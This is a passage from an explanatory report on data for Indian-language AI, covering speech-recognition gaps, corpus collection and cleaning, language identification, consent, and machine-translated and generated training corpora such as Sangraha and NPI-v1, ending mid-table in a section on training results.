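Speech recognition with an overall error rate of 10% might be good enough to launch a helpline, but it could still mishear almost a third of Bhojpuri speakers' words. The census counts them under Hindi, so a test labelled only "Hindi" could hide these errors or leave Bhojpuri speakers out. A useful test gives separate error rates by district or dialect, and for women, men and older speakers. It also checks the words that matter most, such as names of medicines, amounts of money and "not", because a single wrong word can reverse an instruction while barely changing the error rate.

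### Who gets through to an answer

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the weakness with Latin letters could cause nearly 2 million extra sorting errors at the maternal health charity alone. They projected this figure from test results and did not observe patients receiving wrong advice. The people most exposed would be those who write in Latin letters, as most of the charity's Hindi and Telugu users already do.

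We can't tell from the WhatsApp messages who never wrote to the service. Bhatt and colleagues cite figures from around 2019 in which Indian women were 58% less likely than men to connect to the mobile internet, and literacy was 65% among women and 85% among men. Phones have spread since then, but a sample of typed messages still leaves out people who share a phone with relatives, can't type or didn't know about the service. The people in the sample probably have better access to doctors than the people it leaves out.

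Chatbots may help most with private questions, but their mistakes may also be hardest to notice there. *Understanding User Intent in Code-Mixed Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, a study of urban India, notes that stigma keeps many women from seeking reliable information, and that 78% of the country's 15 million abortions take place outside medical facilities. If a woman writes to a chatbot in mixed Hindi and English because she can't ask anyone else, a wrong answer is unlikely to be corrected.

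Measures such as overall usefulness treat every speaker of a language as a user. A public service can get closer to the truth by including access:

share of speakers helped = share who can reach and use the service × share of their questions answered well

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions well in Hindi and 75% in Santali, a gap that looks small. If 60% of Hindi speakers can use the service but only 25% of Santali speakers can, it helps 48% of Hindi speakers and 19% of Santali speakers. Improving the model's Santali to 80% would raise the Santali figure by about one point, while adding a telephone line that recognised spoken Santali might raise it much more.

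A service can find out which improvement is needed by recording how many people start a conversation, rephrase the same question, ask for a human or leave without a usable answer. It should keep these counts separately for each language and for native script, Latin letters and speech. Comparing the number of users in each language with the census will show which communities are missing. The logs don't record why people are missing, so someone also has to go to the clinics and villages where few people use the service and ask.

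## Collecting and cleaning text written by people

The most direct way to fix a shortage of text is to collect more of what speakers have already written or said. This text comes mixed with advertising, duplicates, machine translation and other languages, so researchers must clean it after downloading it.

*INDICLLMSUITE* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes Sangraha, a corpus from AI4Bharat whose "verified" part has 64.3 billion tokens. About 48.6 billion come from websites, 14.6 billion from scanned documents and 1.2 billion from speech. English from Indian sources makes up 12.8 billion of the total, leaving 51.5 billion tokens in the 22 Scheduled languages. People checked the websites but could not have read all the text.

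### Finding sources

Khan and colleagues began with news sites from earlier projects and searched the web for popular keywords. Volunteers suggested sites about food, health, travel and culture. The team also took the largest sites from mC4, an older web corpus, and added every Indian government site.

Volunteers then reviewed the sites that software had found. They rejected sites that were in other languages, contained adult, gambling or abusive content, or had clearly machine-translated text. Many sites, especially those from mC4, failed because they no longer existed. A list of good Indian-language sites can therefore go out of date within a few years.

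Choosing sites by hand gives cleaner text but finds little text in the smallest languages. Sangraha's verified part has 12.6 billion tokens of Hindi, 300,000 of Santali and 60,000 of Dogri, about the length of a novella. FineWeb2, whose developers select pages automatically, has about 600,000 Dogri words, though the accuracy of that count depends on the software that identified the language.

### Identifying the language

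A language detector typically compares the words and short character sequences in a text with those common in each language. Detection is easy when a language has its own script and harder when several languages share one. In *ILID*, Ingle and Mishra (2025) trained nine kinds of detector on 8,000 sentences per language and tested them on another 1,000. The table shows the best F1 score any single detector achieved, where 1 is perfect.

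| Language | Script | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Maithili | Devanagari | 0.88 |
| Dogri | Devanagari | 0.92 |
| Nepali | Devanagari | 0.92 |
| Sindhi | Devanagari | 0.94 |
| Bodo | Devanagari | 0.95 |
| Konkani | Devanagari | 0.97 |
| Marathi | Devanagari | 0.98 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 0.99 |
| Tamil, Telugu, Gujarati, Odia, Santali | A separate script for each | 1.00 |

More sophisticated models are sometimes worse at detecting languages. MuRIL, Google's model trained on Indian text, scored only 0.72 on Santali, where much simpler methods were almost perfect. Ingle and Mishra attribute such failures to a shortage of pretraining text in these languages.

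Scores on the real web would probably be lower, because Ingle and Mishra first removed sentences that an existing detector could not classify confidently. That would have excluded much of the code-mixed and ambiguous text. For CommonLID, Common Crawl's test on ordinary web pages, speakers marked the language of each line. GlotLID, a detector for more than 1,800 languages, averaged 96.5 out of 100 on clean, professionally translated sentences but only 68.6 on CommonLID. CLD2, which Common Crawl uses for its language counts, fell from 87.8 to 79.3. Each average covers only languages that the detector supports and the test includes, so the sets of languages differ.

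CommonLID includes 14 of the 22 Scheduled languages. It leaves out Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Maithili, Manipuri, Nepali, Santali and Sindhi, several of which are among the hardest to detect. Coverage of the others is uneven, with 3,666 lines of Hindi and 204 of Urdu. The paper reports averages across all languages, not a score for each Indian one, but *CommonLID Update* (Burchell, 2026) describes a public leaderboard that gives results by language. These scores may also be too high, because the organisers used existing detectors to choose the pages, so text that no detector recognised had little chance of getting into the test.

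Rare languages suffer most from detection errors. On a set of tests covering 1,351 languages, GlotLID wrongly assigned text to a given language only 0.006% of the time on average. If that rate held for Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl, the number of pages wrongly labelled as Kashmiri would be:

2.16 billion × 0.00006 ≈ 130,000

Earlier figures suggest that the crawl has at most about 1,000 Kashmiri pages, so more than 99% of the "Kashmiri" corpus would be in some other language. The actual error rate depends on which other languages are on the web, since a detector is more likely to mistake Urdu for Kashmiri than to mistake English for it. But the example shows why a detector that is excellent for Hindi can be useless for a small language.

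Language detectors can also skew the subject matter of the collected text. For many small languages, developers have little except Bible translations and other religious text to train a detector on. Common Crawl's paper cites research showing that GlotLID then favours religious pages when it sorts the web. A language model trained on those pages might learn the style of scripture better than that of news reports or text messages.

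Romanised text is harder to identify by language because the script no longer helps. Hindi and Urdu are easy to tell apart in Devanagari and Perso-Arabic, but in Latin letters they share both characters and common letter sequences, as *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) explains. The choice of labels also matters. The Indian census groups Bhojpuri under Hindi, so even a perfectly accurate detector that uses census labels will put Bhojpuri text in the Hindi corpus, where it is hard to separate out later.

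For Sangraha, Khan and colleagues combined three language detectors. They gave the most weight to one built for Indian languages and overruled it only when the other two both identified the same different language with high confidence. This protects against the mistakes of a single detector but not mistakes all three share.

### Removing copies and junk

News agencies sell the same story to many papers, and websites copy one another. To find near-copies, Khan and colleagues broke each document into overlapping runs of five words and compared the sets:

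overlap = runs found in both documents ÷ runs found in either document

Two documents counted as copies if their overlap, the share of all their distinct five-word runs that appear in both, was at least 0.7. A 300-word story has 296 such runs. If an editor changes 12 words that are far apart, each change alters five runs, or 60 in total. The overlap is then 236 ÷ (236 + 60 + 60) = 0.66, so both versions stay in the corpus even though 96% of the words are the same. A lower threshold would catch more of these near-copies but would also delete some stories that only share a long quotation.

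Other filters remove pages full of symbols, repeated phrases or lines that lack closing punctuation, which are often menus. They also remove some useful text. One filter for Sangraha deleted a Hindi lesson on mental arithmetic because it contained so many numbers and mathematical symbols, which Khan and colleagues acknowledge as a flaw. Such losses matter because Hindi web text already has few of these lessons.

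Sangraha also has an "unverified" part of 24 billion tokens, which the team selected from two existing web corpora. They trained a small language model on the verified text and used it to calculate each new document's perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A high perplexity means that the text was hard for the model to predict. The team set the limit for each language so that 20% of a sample of verified documents would fail. Among the new documents, 41% failed in Malayalam and 3% in Telugu. Telugu web text is unlikely to be better than the verified text, which came from hand-picked sites, so the filter must be measuring something other than quality. It probably favours text that resembles the verified sources, which would count against dialect, poetry and informal writing.

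### Machine-translated pages

Machine translation is harder to filter out because it can look like clean, grammatical text. Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, studied 6.4 billion sentences from the web that each had at least one translation elsewhere online. Sentences with versions in many languages tended to be poor translations, which suggests that machines produced them. In languages with little text online, such sentences made up a large share of the web content the researchers had. Many of them seemed to come from low-quality English pages translated in bulk.

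In the study's collection, 57% of the sentences had versions in three or more languages. Some news reports took this to mean that 57% of the web is machine-translated, but the collection excluded sentences with no translation. The figure also isn't specific to Hindi or Tamil pages. Still, the finding helps explain why a Hindi corpus includes so many pages from foreign trading sites.

A model trained on machine-translated pages learns unnatural phrasing. Sangraha's volunteers could reject sites with obvious machine translation, but better translation software now produces text that a reader may not recognize as translated. The date of a page is one of the few remaining clues to whether a person wrote it, so a collector should record it.

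### Getting text out of scans

Books, court papers and magazines contain more careful writing than most websites, and many exist only as scans. Khan and colleagues processed 82 million pages, 74 million of them from the Internet Archive, a free online library. The rest included 2.7 million pages from Parliament and state assemblies and 359,000 from school textbooks, along with radio news bulletins, government magazines and open-university courses.

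Scans matter far more in some languages than in others:

| Language | Tokens in Sangraha's verified part (millions) | Share from scans |
|---|---|---|
| Sanskrit | 1,329 | 96% |
| Assamese | 292 | 56% |
| Urdu | 3,658 | 49% |
| Odia | 1,177 | 44% |
| Bengali | 10,604 | 39% |
| Hindi | 12,617 | 19% |
| Malayalam | 2,731 | 3% |

The team used Google's text-recognition service, which returns the characters on each page with their positions. It didn't support Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri or Sindhi, so the team left out the Internet Archive's books in all seven. The Archive was the largest source of books, and these languages were among those where books were most needed.

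To save money and avoid errors, the team also skipped blurry scans and documents of fewer than 25 pages. After text recognition, they deleted pages with overlapping blocks of text, large gaps, tables or uncertain characters. The remaining 14.6 billion tokens average about 177 per scanned page, or roughly 65 to 135 words with their tokenizer. A full page of prose usually has several hundred words, so the team probably lost most of the text. Better handling of tables and columns might recover a lot of it without more scanning.

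If text-recognition software gets 98% of characters right and its errors are independent, it gets a six-character word right 0.98⁶ ≈ 89% of the time, so about one such word in nine has a mistake. A language model can learn grammar from such text, but the mistakes are more serious in names, dates and doses of medicine. In September 2026, a centre at IIT Madras released a text-recognition model for Indian languages, made with AI4Bharat, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT Madras' CoE Rolls Out Four AI Models for Indian Languages* (2026). Before running such a model on a whole library, a developer should have speakers correct a few dozen pages in each script and count the errors.

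Kunchukuttan describes other sources of text besides ordinary web pages. The Pralekha corpus contains government press releases, many of them published in several languages. The MILA project has gathered textbooks from school boards and documents from the National Digital Library of India. Kunchukuttan also recommends fieldwork, university research and the government's Tribal Research Institutes as sources for small languages.

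### Having speakers check a sample

For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer et al., 2022), volunteers read samples from 205 single-language corpora in five large public collections. At least 15 corpora had no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. Some corpora were labelled with the wrong language. The worst problems were obvious even to people who didn't speak the language well, so the corpus developers could have found them with little effort.

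A sample of 100 random lines is enough to catch a failure of that kind. Its margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points either way, which is too wide for comparing two good corpora but narrow enough to easily tell a good one from a worthless one. The sample should come from the finished corpus rather than the list of sources, because a good site can still produce a page of broken menus. Each language also needs its own sample, since one drawn from all of Sangraha would almost never include a Dogri sentence.

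Finding speakers can be difficult. The CommonLID organisers ran online events with language groups and offered co-authorship to anyone who annotated at least 100 documents. Only 12.9% of the lines had more than one annotator, because they found only one volunteer for many languages. Annotators disagreed on 3.2% of those lines, and many of the disagreements concerned varieties of Arabic or stray English.

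### Recording speech

Transcribing speech can provide text where almost none exists in writing. Khan and colleagues transcribed about 80,000 hours of Hindi YouTube videos by machine and added subtitles, lecture transcripts and the Prime Minister's monthly radio talks. Many of the subtitles, lectures and talks are human translations, so even the "verified" part isn't entirely native text.

Recordings produce much less text than their length suggests. Sangraha has 869 million tokens of Hindi from speech, or at most about 11,000 per hour of video. AI4Bharat has also collected MahaDhwani, 279,000 hours of raw audio in 22 languages. At that rate, transcribing all of it would add about 3 billion tokens, or about 5% of Sangraha's verified part. Speech is useful mainly for its variety, because people talk about subjects and use expressions that rarely appear in news articles.

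Sorting recordings by language is also unreliable. In *A Comparative Study of Pre-trained Speech Encoders and Training Objectives* (2026), one of two systems labelled almost all spoken Urdu as Hindi, and both confused Sadri, Chhattisgarhi and Surgujia, three related languages of central India. Speakers may also switch languages. *Anuvani-LID* (2026), a study of spoken-language detection, notes that some Maithili speakers commonly shift to Hindi when they talk to people from other areas, so a collector from elsewhere could end up recording Hindi instead of Maithili.

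Larger projects work with local speakers. For *IndicVoices* (2024), AI4Bharat collected 7,348 hours of speech, most of it spontaneous rather than read aloud, from 16,237 people in 145 districts, covering all 22 Scheduled languages. The team had transcribed only 1,639 hours when it published the first version, because transcription takes longer than recording.

Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme, runs a campaign called Bhasha Daan ("language donation"), in which volunteers read sentences aloud, transcribe recordings, translate text and label pictures. This approach works best in languages whose speakers are already online and used to typing. For a language with no digital text, collectors have to create the material with speakers. They can record people telling stories or describing pictures, agree on a script and spelling, and then transcribe the recordings.

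Bhashini has begun to support such languages. It and the Indian Institute of Science have built models that read text aloud in Sourashtra, a minority language outside the Schedule, according to Odisha Diary's *BHASHINI and IISc Bangaluru* (2026). These models need recordings matched with written sentences, and the sentences could also start a text corpus. The Ministry of Tribal Affairs has a separate platform, Adi Vaani, which it plans to turn into a national repository of dictionaries and research on tribal languages. Hindustan Times' *Centre plans national repository to preserve tribal languages* (2026) reports an estimate that more than 400 of India's 780 spoken languages are tribal or indigenous.

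Small projects can make a difference at this scale. For *AdiBhashaa*, Singh and Kumar worked with native speakers to produce about 20,000 sentences each in Bhili, Gondi, Mundari and Santali, paired with Hindi. At eight words per sentence, the Santali portion has about 160,000 words, roughly as much as Khan and colleagues found in the verified part of Sangraha. But the sentences were made for translation, so they may not cover what Santali speakers would choose to write about.

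### Permission and ownership

Collectors usually release text under an open licence. AIKosh, the Indian government's dataset portal, lists IndicCorp v2, an older AI4Bharat corpus, under a public-domain dedication, and Sangraha under a licence that requires only credit. But collectors can license only the rights they hold. A newspaper may still own the copyright in articles in a corpus, so a developer who wants to sell a model needs to consider each source's copyright as well as the collection's licence.

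Common Crawl says site owners can opt out with a standard file that its crawler obeys. This gives a choice to the owner of a forum but not to the people who wrote the posts. Its paper also warns that owners of good text are increasingly withdrawing permission to use it. JW300, a collection of religious translations that included many small languages, is no longer available to researchers because its owner withdrew permission.

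The CommonLID team argues that language communities should own their data and get credit for their work, so it offered co-authorship. It also released the dataset under an open licence, which lets any company use it without asking the communities again. Open release helps small developers, but it takes away a community's power to refuse a particular use or demand payment. Karya, an Indian non-profit, goes further. *Time* reported in 2023 that Karya paid people about $5 an hour to record speech and passed on the proceeds when it resold the data.

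Consent is especially important in field recordings, where a voice can identify a speaker and a story may belong to a family or a community. Before recording, collectors should explain whether companies may use the material, how much speakers will be paid, and whether a speaker can withdraw the material later. Withdrawal is practical only if each document has a record of its source, date, licence and consent. Collectors should also tell speakers that removing a document from a corpus doesn't remove it from models already trained on it.

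### Comparing the corpora

| Corpus | Size | Coverage | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicCorp v2 | 20.9 billion tokens | 23 Indian languages and English | Open |
| Sangraha, verified part | 64.3 billion tokens | 22 Scheduled languages and Indian English | Open |
| FineWeb2 | 10–11 billion Hindi words | Worldwide, with under a million words each in Bodo, Dogri and Santali | Open |
| HPLT 3.0 | 19.4 billion Hindi words | Worldwide | Open |
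| MILA | 410 billion tokens | Indian languages | Unreleased as of early 2026 |

*Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (Doddapaneni, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2023) reports the size of IndicCorp v2. Kunchukuttan explains that the corpus was built as a collection of sentences for small models, so it's a poor choice for training a chatbot to follow a long argument. The other corpora keep documents whole. HPLT 3.0 is the largest openly available source of Hindi text, but Sangraha's verified part is a better choice for a developer who wants text from scans and known sources.

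MILA could ease the shortage of Indian-language text, because its developers report several times as much of it as Sangraha's verified part contains and have scored its quality. They promised to release MILA but had not done so when Kunchukuttan wrote in 2026, and it still seems to be unreleased. Until it is released, nobody outside the project can check how much of the text is new, which languages it helps or how clean it is.

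### What collected text adds, and its limits

Conneau and colleagues' experiments with Urdu are the best evidence that collecting more text improves a model. Training on Common Crawl text gave better results than training on the much smaller Urdu Wikipedia, though the gain was smaller when the model also trained on other languages.

Some evidence also comes from Konkani, a smaller language. In Barbosa and colleagues' test, IndicBERT-v2, which Doddapaneni and colleagues trained on IndicCorp v2, was far better than XLM-R at telling meaningful Konkani from nonsense. The models differ in other ways, so the corpus may not explain the whole difference. IndicBERT-v2 still seemed to have learned little about life in Goa, and Oji and colleagues' Persian experiment suggests that fixing this would take Konkani text about Goa itself.

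Khan and colleagues left training a model on Sangraha to later work, so it is still uncertain whether text from its hand-checked sites is better training data than an ordinary crawl. A fair test would train two copies of the same model, one on each source, with equal amounts of text, and then compare their language and knowledge.

For the large languages, the limit is how much people have written and how much of it collectors can reach. Even MILA's 410 billion tokens, spread over many languages, are about 3% of FineWeb's 14 trillion for English. Better text recognition could still add useful books in Bengali, Urdu or Odia, but not enough to close this gap.

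A more basic problem for the smallest languages is a lack of text. Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri and Santali together have 36 million speakers but make up less than 0.1% of the Indian-language text in Sangraha's verified part. If 1,000 Dogri speakers each wrote 500 words a day for a year, they would produce about 180 million words. That is roughly 300 times the amount of Dogri in FineWeb2, though FineWeb2 would still have 60 times as much Hindi. Paying people to write on that scale could greatly improve how well a model handles Dogri. It would be worth trying first with a few dozen writers, on subjects that Dogri speakers say they need.

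## Training on translated and generated text

The hand-checked part of Sangraha has about 60,000 tokens of Dogri. NPI-v1, which NVIDIA and AI4Bharat translated from English, has almost 40 billion. The two projects count tokens differently, but that can't explain much of the gap. Wherever a working translation model exists, the amount of text a developer can make depends on the computing budget rather than on how much people have written in that language.

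Translation also supplies knowledge about subjects that Indian-language websites rarely cover, such as chemistry or programming. A developer can translate English documents on these subjects into Odia, and a model trained on the translations learns some of the subject matter as well as the language.

A translated American first-aid page still gives 911 as the emergency number, although India's is 112. Translated text may also follow English word order or render idioms word for word, and it usually uses a narrower range of words than native text. Linguists call such language "translationese". The translation also keeps mistakes from the English and adds new ones, such as a dropped "not" or a changed number.

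### Early translated corpora

For Sangraha, Khan and colleagues translated all of English Wikimedia (Wikipedia and its sister projects) into 14 Indian languages. According to *INDICLLMSUITE*, this produced nearly 90 billion tokens, and a version in Latin letters added another 72 billion. The eight languages they left out, including Bodo, Dogri and Santali, were among those with the least text.

They used IndicTrans2, a translation model that works on one sentence at a time and loses line breaks and other formatting, so they wrote software to split documents into sentences and reassemble them after translation. This restores the layout, but each sentence is still translated without its context. Hindi verbs mark gender, for example, so translating "The doctor arrived late" on its own requires guessing whether the doctor is a man or a woman.

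In *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data*, Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024) tested whether models can learn from translated text by training small models on English web pages translated into Hindi and Gujarati with IndicTrans2. They also used a 28-million-parameter model trained on native text to filter out translated documents with high perplexity. The Hindi models below have 85 million parameters and the Gujarati ones 28 million. "Understanding" is average accuracy on tasks such as classifying news stories, and "writing" measures overlap with reference texts such as headlines and summaries.

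| Training text | Hindi, understanding | Hindi, writing | Gujarati, understanding | Gujarati, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 77.6 | 32.0 | 80.0 | 15.5 |
| Translated, unfiltered | 74.3 | 31.1 | 77.7 | 14.4 |
| Translated, filtered | 76.6 | 31.1 | 79.6 | 15.3 |
| Translated, filtered, then some native | 77.5 | – | 80.2 | – |

Filtering removed most of the gap in understanding, and a little native text at the end of training removed nearly all the rest. But the models in the last row trained on 10% more text than the others, so some of their improvement may come from longer training. Translated text did worse on Hindi film reviews than on average. Accuracy there fell from 72.6% with native text to 64.4% with unfiltered translations, and filtering raised it only to 69.0%. Reviewers express opinions through idiom and irony, which translation handles badly.

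Doshi and colleagues also trained English models on text translated from Hindi. These did relatively badly at judging whether an English sentence was grammatical, scoring 34.0 with filtered text against 40.3 for a model trained on native English. In a comparison of smaller models, training on text translated from Gujarati gave an average score of 60.5 across English tasks, against 68.6 for text translated from Hindi. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the Gujarati translations were weaker, or that Hindi web pages already contain more English.

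The paper's title is too optimistic, because IndicTrans2 itself had to be trained on existing Hindi and Gujarati text. A language with almost no text is likely to have a poor translation model, so translation works best where the shortage is moderate.

### Text that a model writes

A developer can also ask a model to write new documents. *BhashaKritika*, by Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, describes a corpus of about 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages, made at the Indian company Krutrim. Most of it is generated, and the rest is translated from Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written English. The source and output lengths below are averages.

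| How they made the text | Tokens kept (billions) | Source (words) | Output (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from an English web document | 382.9 | 150 | 414 |
| Written from an Indian-language web document | 62.9 | 186 | 460 |
| Translated from English | 55.3 | 540 | 572 |
| Written around a persona | 37.2 | 34 | 242 |
| Maths lesson written around a solved problem | 4.8 | 236 | 624 |
| Written from search results on an Indian topic | 0.1 | 124 | 568 |

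A persona is a short description of an invented person, such as a software engineer in Bangalore who goes to the gym at night. Personas are meant to vary the style and subject of the text.

Generation, unlike translation, can add a lot of new content. When a model expands a 150-word document to 414 words, much of the added text comes from its own parameters, and some of it may be false. Manoj and colleagues filtered out text that was in the wrong language, repetitive, oddly phrased or generally low in quality, which removed between 1% and 5% of the output. None of these filters checks facts, so fluent but false text would pass. The maths lessons are less likely to contain errors because each starts from a problem with a verified solution.

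The table also shows how little of the corpus began with Indian material. Seventy per cent came from English web documents, although some of these were about India. To add Indian subjects, Manoj and colleagues collected over 10,000 topic titles from Wikipedia's India category, selected those missing from their corpus, and had a model write about them using search results. The resulting text made up about 0.02% of the tokens. Yet in a separate test, starting from Indian-language documents produced slightly cleaner text than starting from English ones in all eight languages tested.

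Generated text also repeats stereotypes. In the Hindi part of the corpus, Manoj and colleagues measured how closely words for social groups were associated with positive and negative words. A score above about 1 indicates a strong stereotype. For religion, textbook-style passages scored 1.14, which is still strongly biased but less so than the web pages they came from, which scored 1.43.

Manoj and colleagues also trained billion-parameter models on the corpus, but the results are hard to interpret. In one experiment, they first trained a model on 15 billion tokens of Indian-language web text, then trained one copy on the same text again and another on *BhashaKritika*. The two copies scored almost equally, including 23.5% and 23.6% on MILU, where guessing gets about 25%. Scores on the other tests were also close to guessing, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a difference between the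 corpora.

A second experiment started from a more capable model and trained it on 50 billion tokens, 30% of them Indian-language. Using *BhashaKritika* instead of web text raised accuracy from 61.7% to 63.1% on classifying opinions, but lowered it from 78.2% to 73.6% on recognising paraphrases and from 43.3% to 40.3% on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Generated text can apparently replace web text for some purposes, but these results don't show that it is better.

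### How NVIDIA and AI4Bharat made NPI-v1

NPI-v1 relies on translation alone. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* describes a process for the twelve languages with the most resources: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu.

1. The team samples English documents of fewer than 4,096 tokens from 15 parts of Nemotron-CC v2, an English training corpus.
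2. Gemma-4-31B, the open Google model, translates each document in one piece. Its instructions are to keep the facts, names and layout, and to leave code, formulas and web addresses unchanged.
3. The same model compares the translation with the English and gives it a score from 0 to 100 for meaning, fluency, terminology, style and formatting. It also marks each error and explains it.
4. The team accepts translations that score at least 75.
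5. For the rest, the model gets the English, the translation and the list of errors, and writes a corrected version. It then scores the new version, which the team accepts at 75 or above and otherwise discards.
6. The team removes duplicate records and keeps an identifier that links every translation to its English source. Gemma also converts about a tenth of the text into Latin letters.

Much of NPI-v1 is a machine translation of English text that was itself machine-generated. Two fifths of the English sample is question-and-answer text that NVIDIA generated from web pages, and the sample also includes rewritten Wikipedia articles. About 12% comes from collections of mathematical web pages and maths textbooks.

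IndicTrans2 translated single sentences better than Gemma, averaging 53.8 to Gemma's 49.6 on a standard test in the twelve languages, scored with chrF++, a measure of overlap with human translations. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat still chose Gemma because specialist models that did well on sentences didn't always translate complete documents well when these contained tables, code and equations. They haven't published those document comparisons, so nobody else can check how large Gemma's advantage was.

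About 95% of the English text that entered the process ended up in the corpus, but some languages needed far more rewriting than others.

| Language | Source text accepted at the first attempt | Share of final tokens from rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 93% | 5% |
| Marathi | 90% | 8% |
| Malayalam | 76% | 20% |
| Tamil | 67% | 28% |
| Odia | 66% | 29% |
| Kannada | 57% | 36% |

Stray text in other scripts may be part of the reason. An early check flagged text in other scripts in 30% of Kannada documents and 41% of Odia ones, compared with 0.4% of Hindi ones. Some Kannada translations contained Korean words. These percentages aren't error rates, because the check also flagged foreign text that belonged in the document. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat don't report how much stray text remained after rewriting.

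The corpus has 2.83 trillion tokens, but much of it probably repeats the same knowledge in different languages. Each of the twelve languages started with about 119 billion tokens of English (1,426 billion ÷ 12). Hindi, Nepali and Urdu ended up with almost the same number of documents, around 172 million each, which suggests that the languages share most of their source documents. A model trained on all twelve may therefore read the same chemistry lesson many times, which gives it practice in each language but doesn't teach it any more chemistry.

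### Separate routes for ten smaller languages

Gemma was much weaker in several of the other ten languages. In Bodo it scored 19.5 on the sentence test, against 44.0 for IndicTrans2. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat therefore used a specialist model, Indic Translate, for these languages and kept Gemma to judge the translations. They set a separate acceptance threshold for each language and didn't rewrite rejected translations.

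For eight of the ten languages (Assamese, Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Sanskrit and Sindhi), the specialist model translates whole documents. The team instead divides long Santali documents into overlapping sections and translates each one separately. Gemma then picks the best wording for each passage, using the neighbouring sections as context, and makes small corrections so that the parts fit together.

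Translating long documents directly into Manipuri in the Meitei Mayek script gave unstable results, so NVIDIA and AI4Bharat translate into Bengali script first and then convert the letters to Meitei Mayek. Some Bengali letters convert to the same Meitei Mayek letter, so this step can erase spelling distinctions. Some names also stay in Latin letters. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat acknowledge that Manipuri readers still need to check these cases.

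These languages also have much less English source text, from 6.6 billion tokens for Manipuri to 23.4 billion for Dogri. Even so, the translations outnumber native text so heavily that a model trained on both would learn Dogri almost entirely from machine translations. If the translation model always gets some verb form wrong, the new model's training data will contain almost no correct examples of it.

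### Who checks the translations?

For the twelve larger languages, Gemma judges its own translations. A model that misinterprets an English phrase may repeat the mistake when it checks the translation, and it may also give higher ratings to its own style. In a test with deliberate errors, Gemma was worst at detecting missing information and leftover English words. Its difficulty with missing information is serious because a translation that omits a sentence can still read well.

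The score can also hide specific errors. Gemma sometimes put Hindi digits into code and formulas, where they don't belong. When the team removed an instruction that encouraged this, these errors fell from 1,012 to 607 in a test sample, but the average score rose only from 96.0 to 96.1. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed the improvement, and would presumably miss an equally large deterioration.

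People have checked only small samples. The first review covered 92 Hindi documents, and later reviews found more leftover English and inconsistent technical terms. Nobody has yet established how well Gemma's scores agree with native speakers' judgement in the ten smaller languages. Gemma's low translation score for Bodo is a reason to doubt its scores for Bodo text, although it may read the language better than it writes it.

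Native speakers rejected 27% of the accepted benchmark translations, but that rate can't be applied to NPI-v1 because the texts and instructions were different. More errors are also acceptable in training text than in test questions, because a model learns from patterns across millions of documents. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but the model learns mistakes that the translator makes every time.

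### What the training experiments found

To test the data, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat continued the pretraining of Nemotron Nano, an NVIDIA model. They ran each version once, on 100 billion tokens, of which 45 billion were Indian-language text. The other 55 billion were mostly English text, code and mathematics.

The first comparison used only corpora that were already public. The MILU scores are averages over ten Indian languages and English.

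| Indian-language training text | MILU |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 47.1 |
| Sangraha's translated Wikimedia text | 60.8 |
| FineWeb2 and FinePDFs (web pages and PDFs) | 61.7 |
| Sangraha's web text | 62.0 |
| Sangraha's web text, FineWeb2 and FinePDFs | 62.1 |
| All of these sources | 63.3 |

Training on translated text gave almost as good a result on MILU as training on native text, even though MILU's questions come from Indian exams and the translations come from the English Wikipedia. Combining the two gave the best result, with translated text making up 8 billion of the 45 billion tokens. The proportions of the other sources also changed, so translation may not account for all of the 1.2-point gain over native text alone. Each data mix was trained on only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to interpret.

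The second comparison added NPI-v1. The new mixture had 25 billion tokens from NPI-v1 and 20 billion of Sangraha's web text. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, ARC-Challenge covers school science and GSM8K covers school maths.

| Training text | MILU | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public sources | 63.2 | 40.2 | 84.2 | 67.7 |
| Sangraha's web text and NPI-v1 | 64.5 | 41.8 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
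| Gain | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

These results are encouraging, but they don't show how translated text compares with native text, because the public mixture already included Sangraha's translations. The two mixtures differ in the amount of translated text, its English sources, the model that translated it and how the developers checked it. NPI-v1 also includes a lot of mathematics, while the public corpora consist largely of news, web pages and encyclopaedia articles. That difference alone could explain why the largest gain was in maths.

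NVIDIA and AI4Bharat suggest that Indian-language training may instead have helped the model use mathematical skills it had learned from English. Training the model on the same additional documents in English could test this. If its Tamil maths improved by nearly as much, the content of the documents would matter more than their language.

The tests may also favour models trained on translated text. All except MILU were translated from English, so their wording is similar to that of the translated lessons. MILU also contains many machine-translated questions in some languages. The runs used only translations that Gemma had accepted at the first attempt, in the twelve larger languages. No experiment has shown whether the rewritten text or the Bodo, Dogri and Santali text improves a model.

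### How quickly the gains shrink

A third set of runs used one Indian language at a time and varied the amount of NPI-v1 text available.

| Available NPI-v1 text (tokens) | Punjabi, MILU | Punjabi, GSM8K | Malayalam, MILU | Malayalam, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.7 | 59.7 | 69.2 |
| 10 billion | 63.1 | 78.2 | 62.3 | 76.5 |
| 20 billion | 65.2 | 78.9 | – | – |
| 30 billion | 65.8 | 79.8 | 63.2 | 78.7 |
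| 50 billion | – | – | 64.0 | 78.5 |

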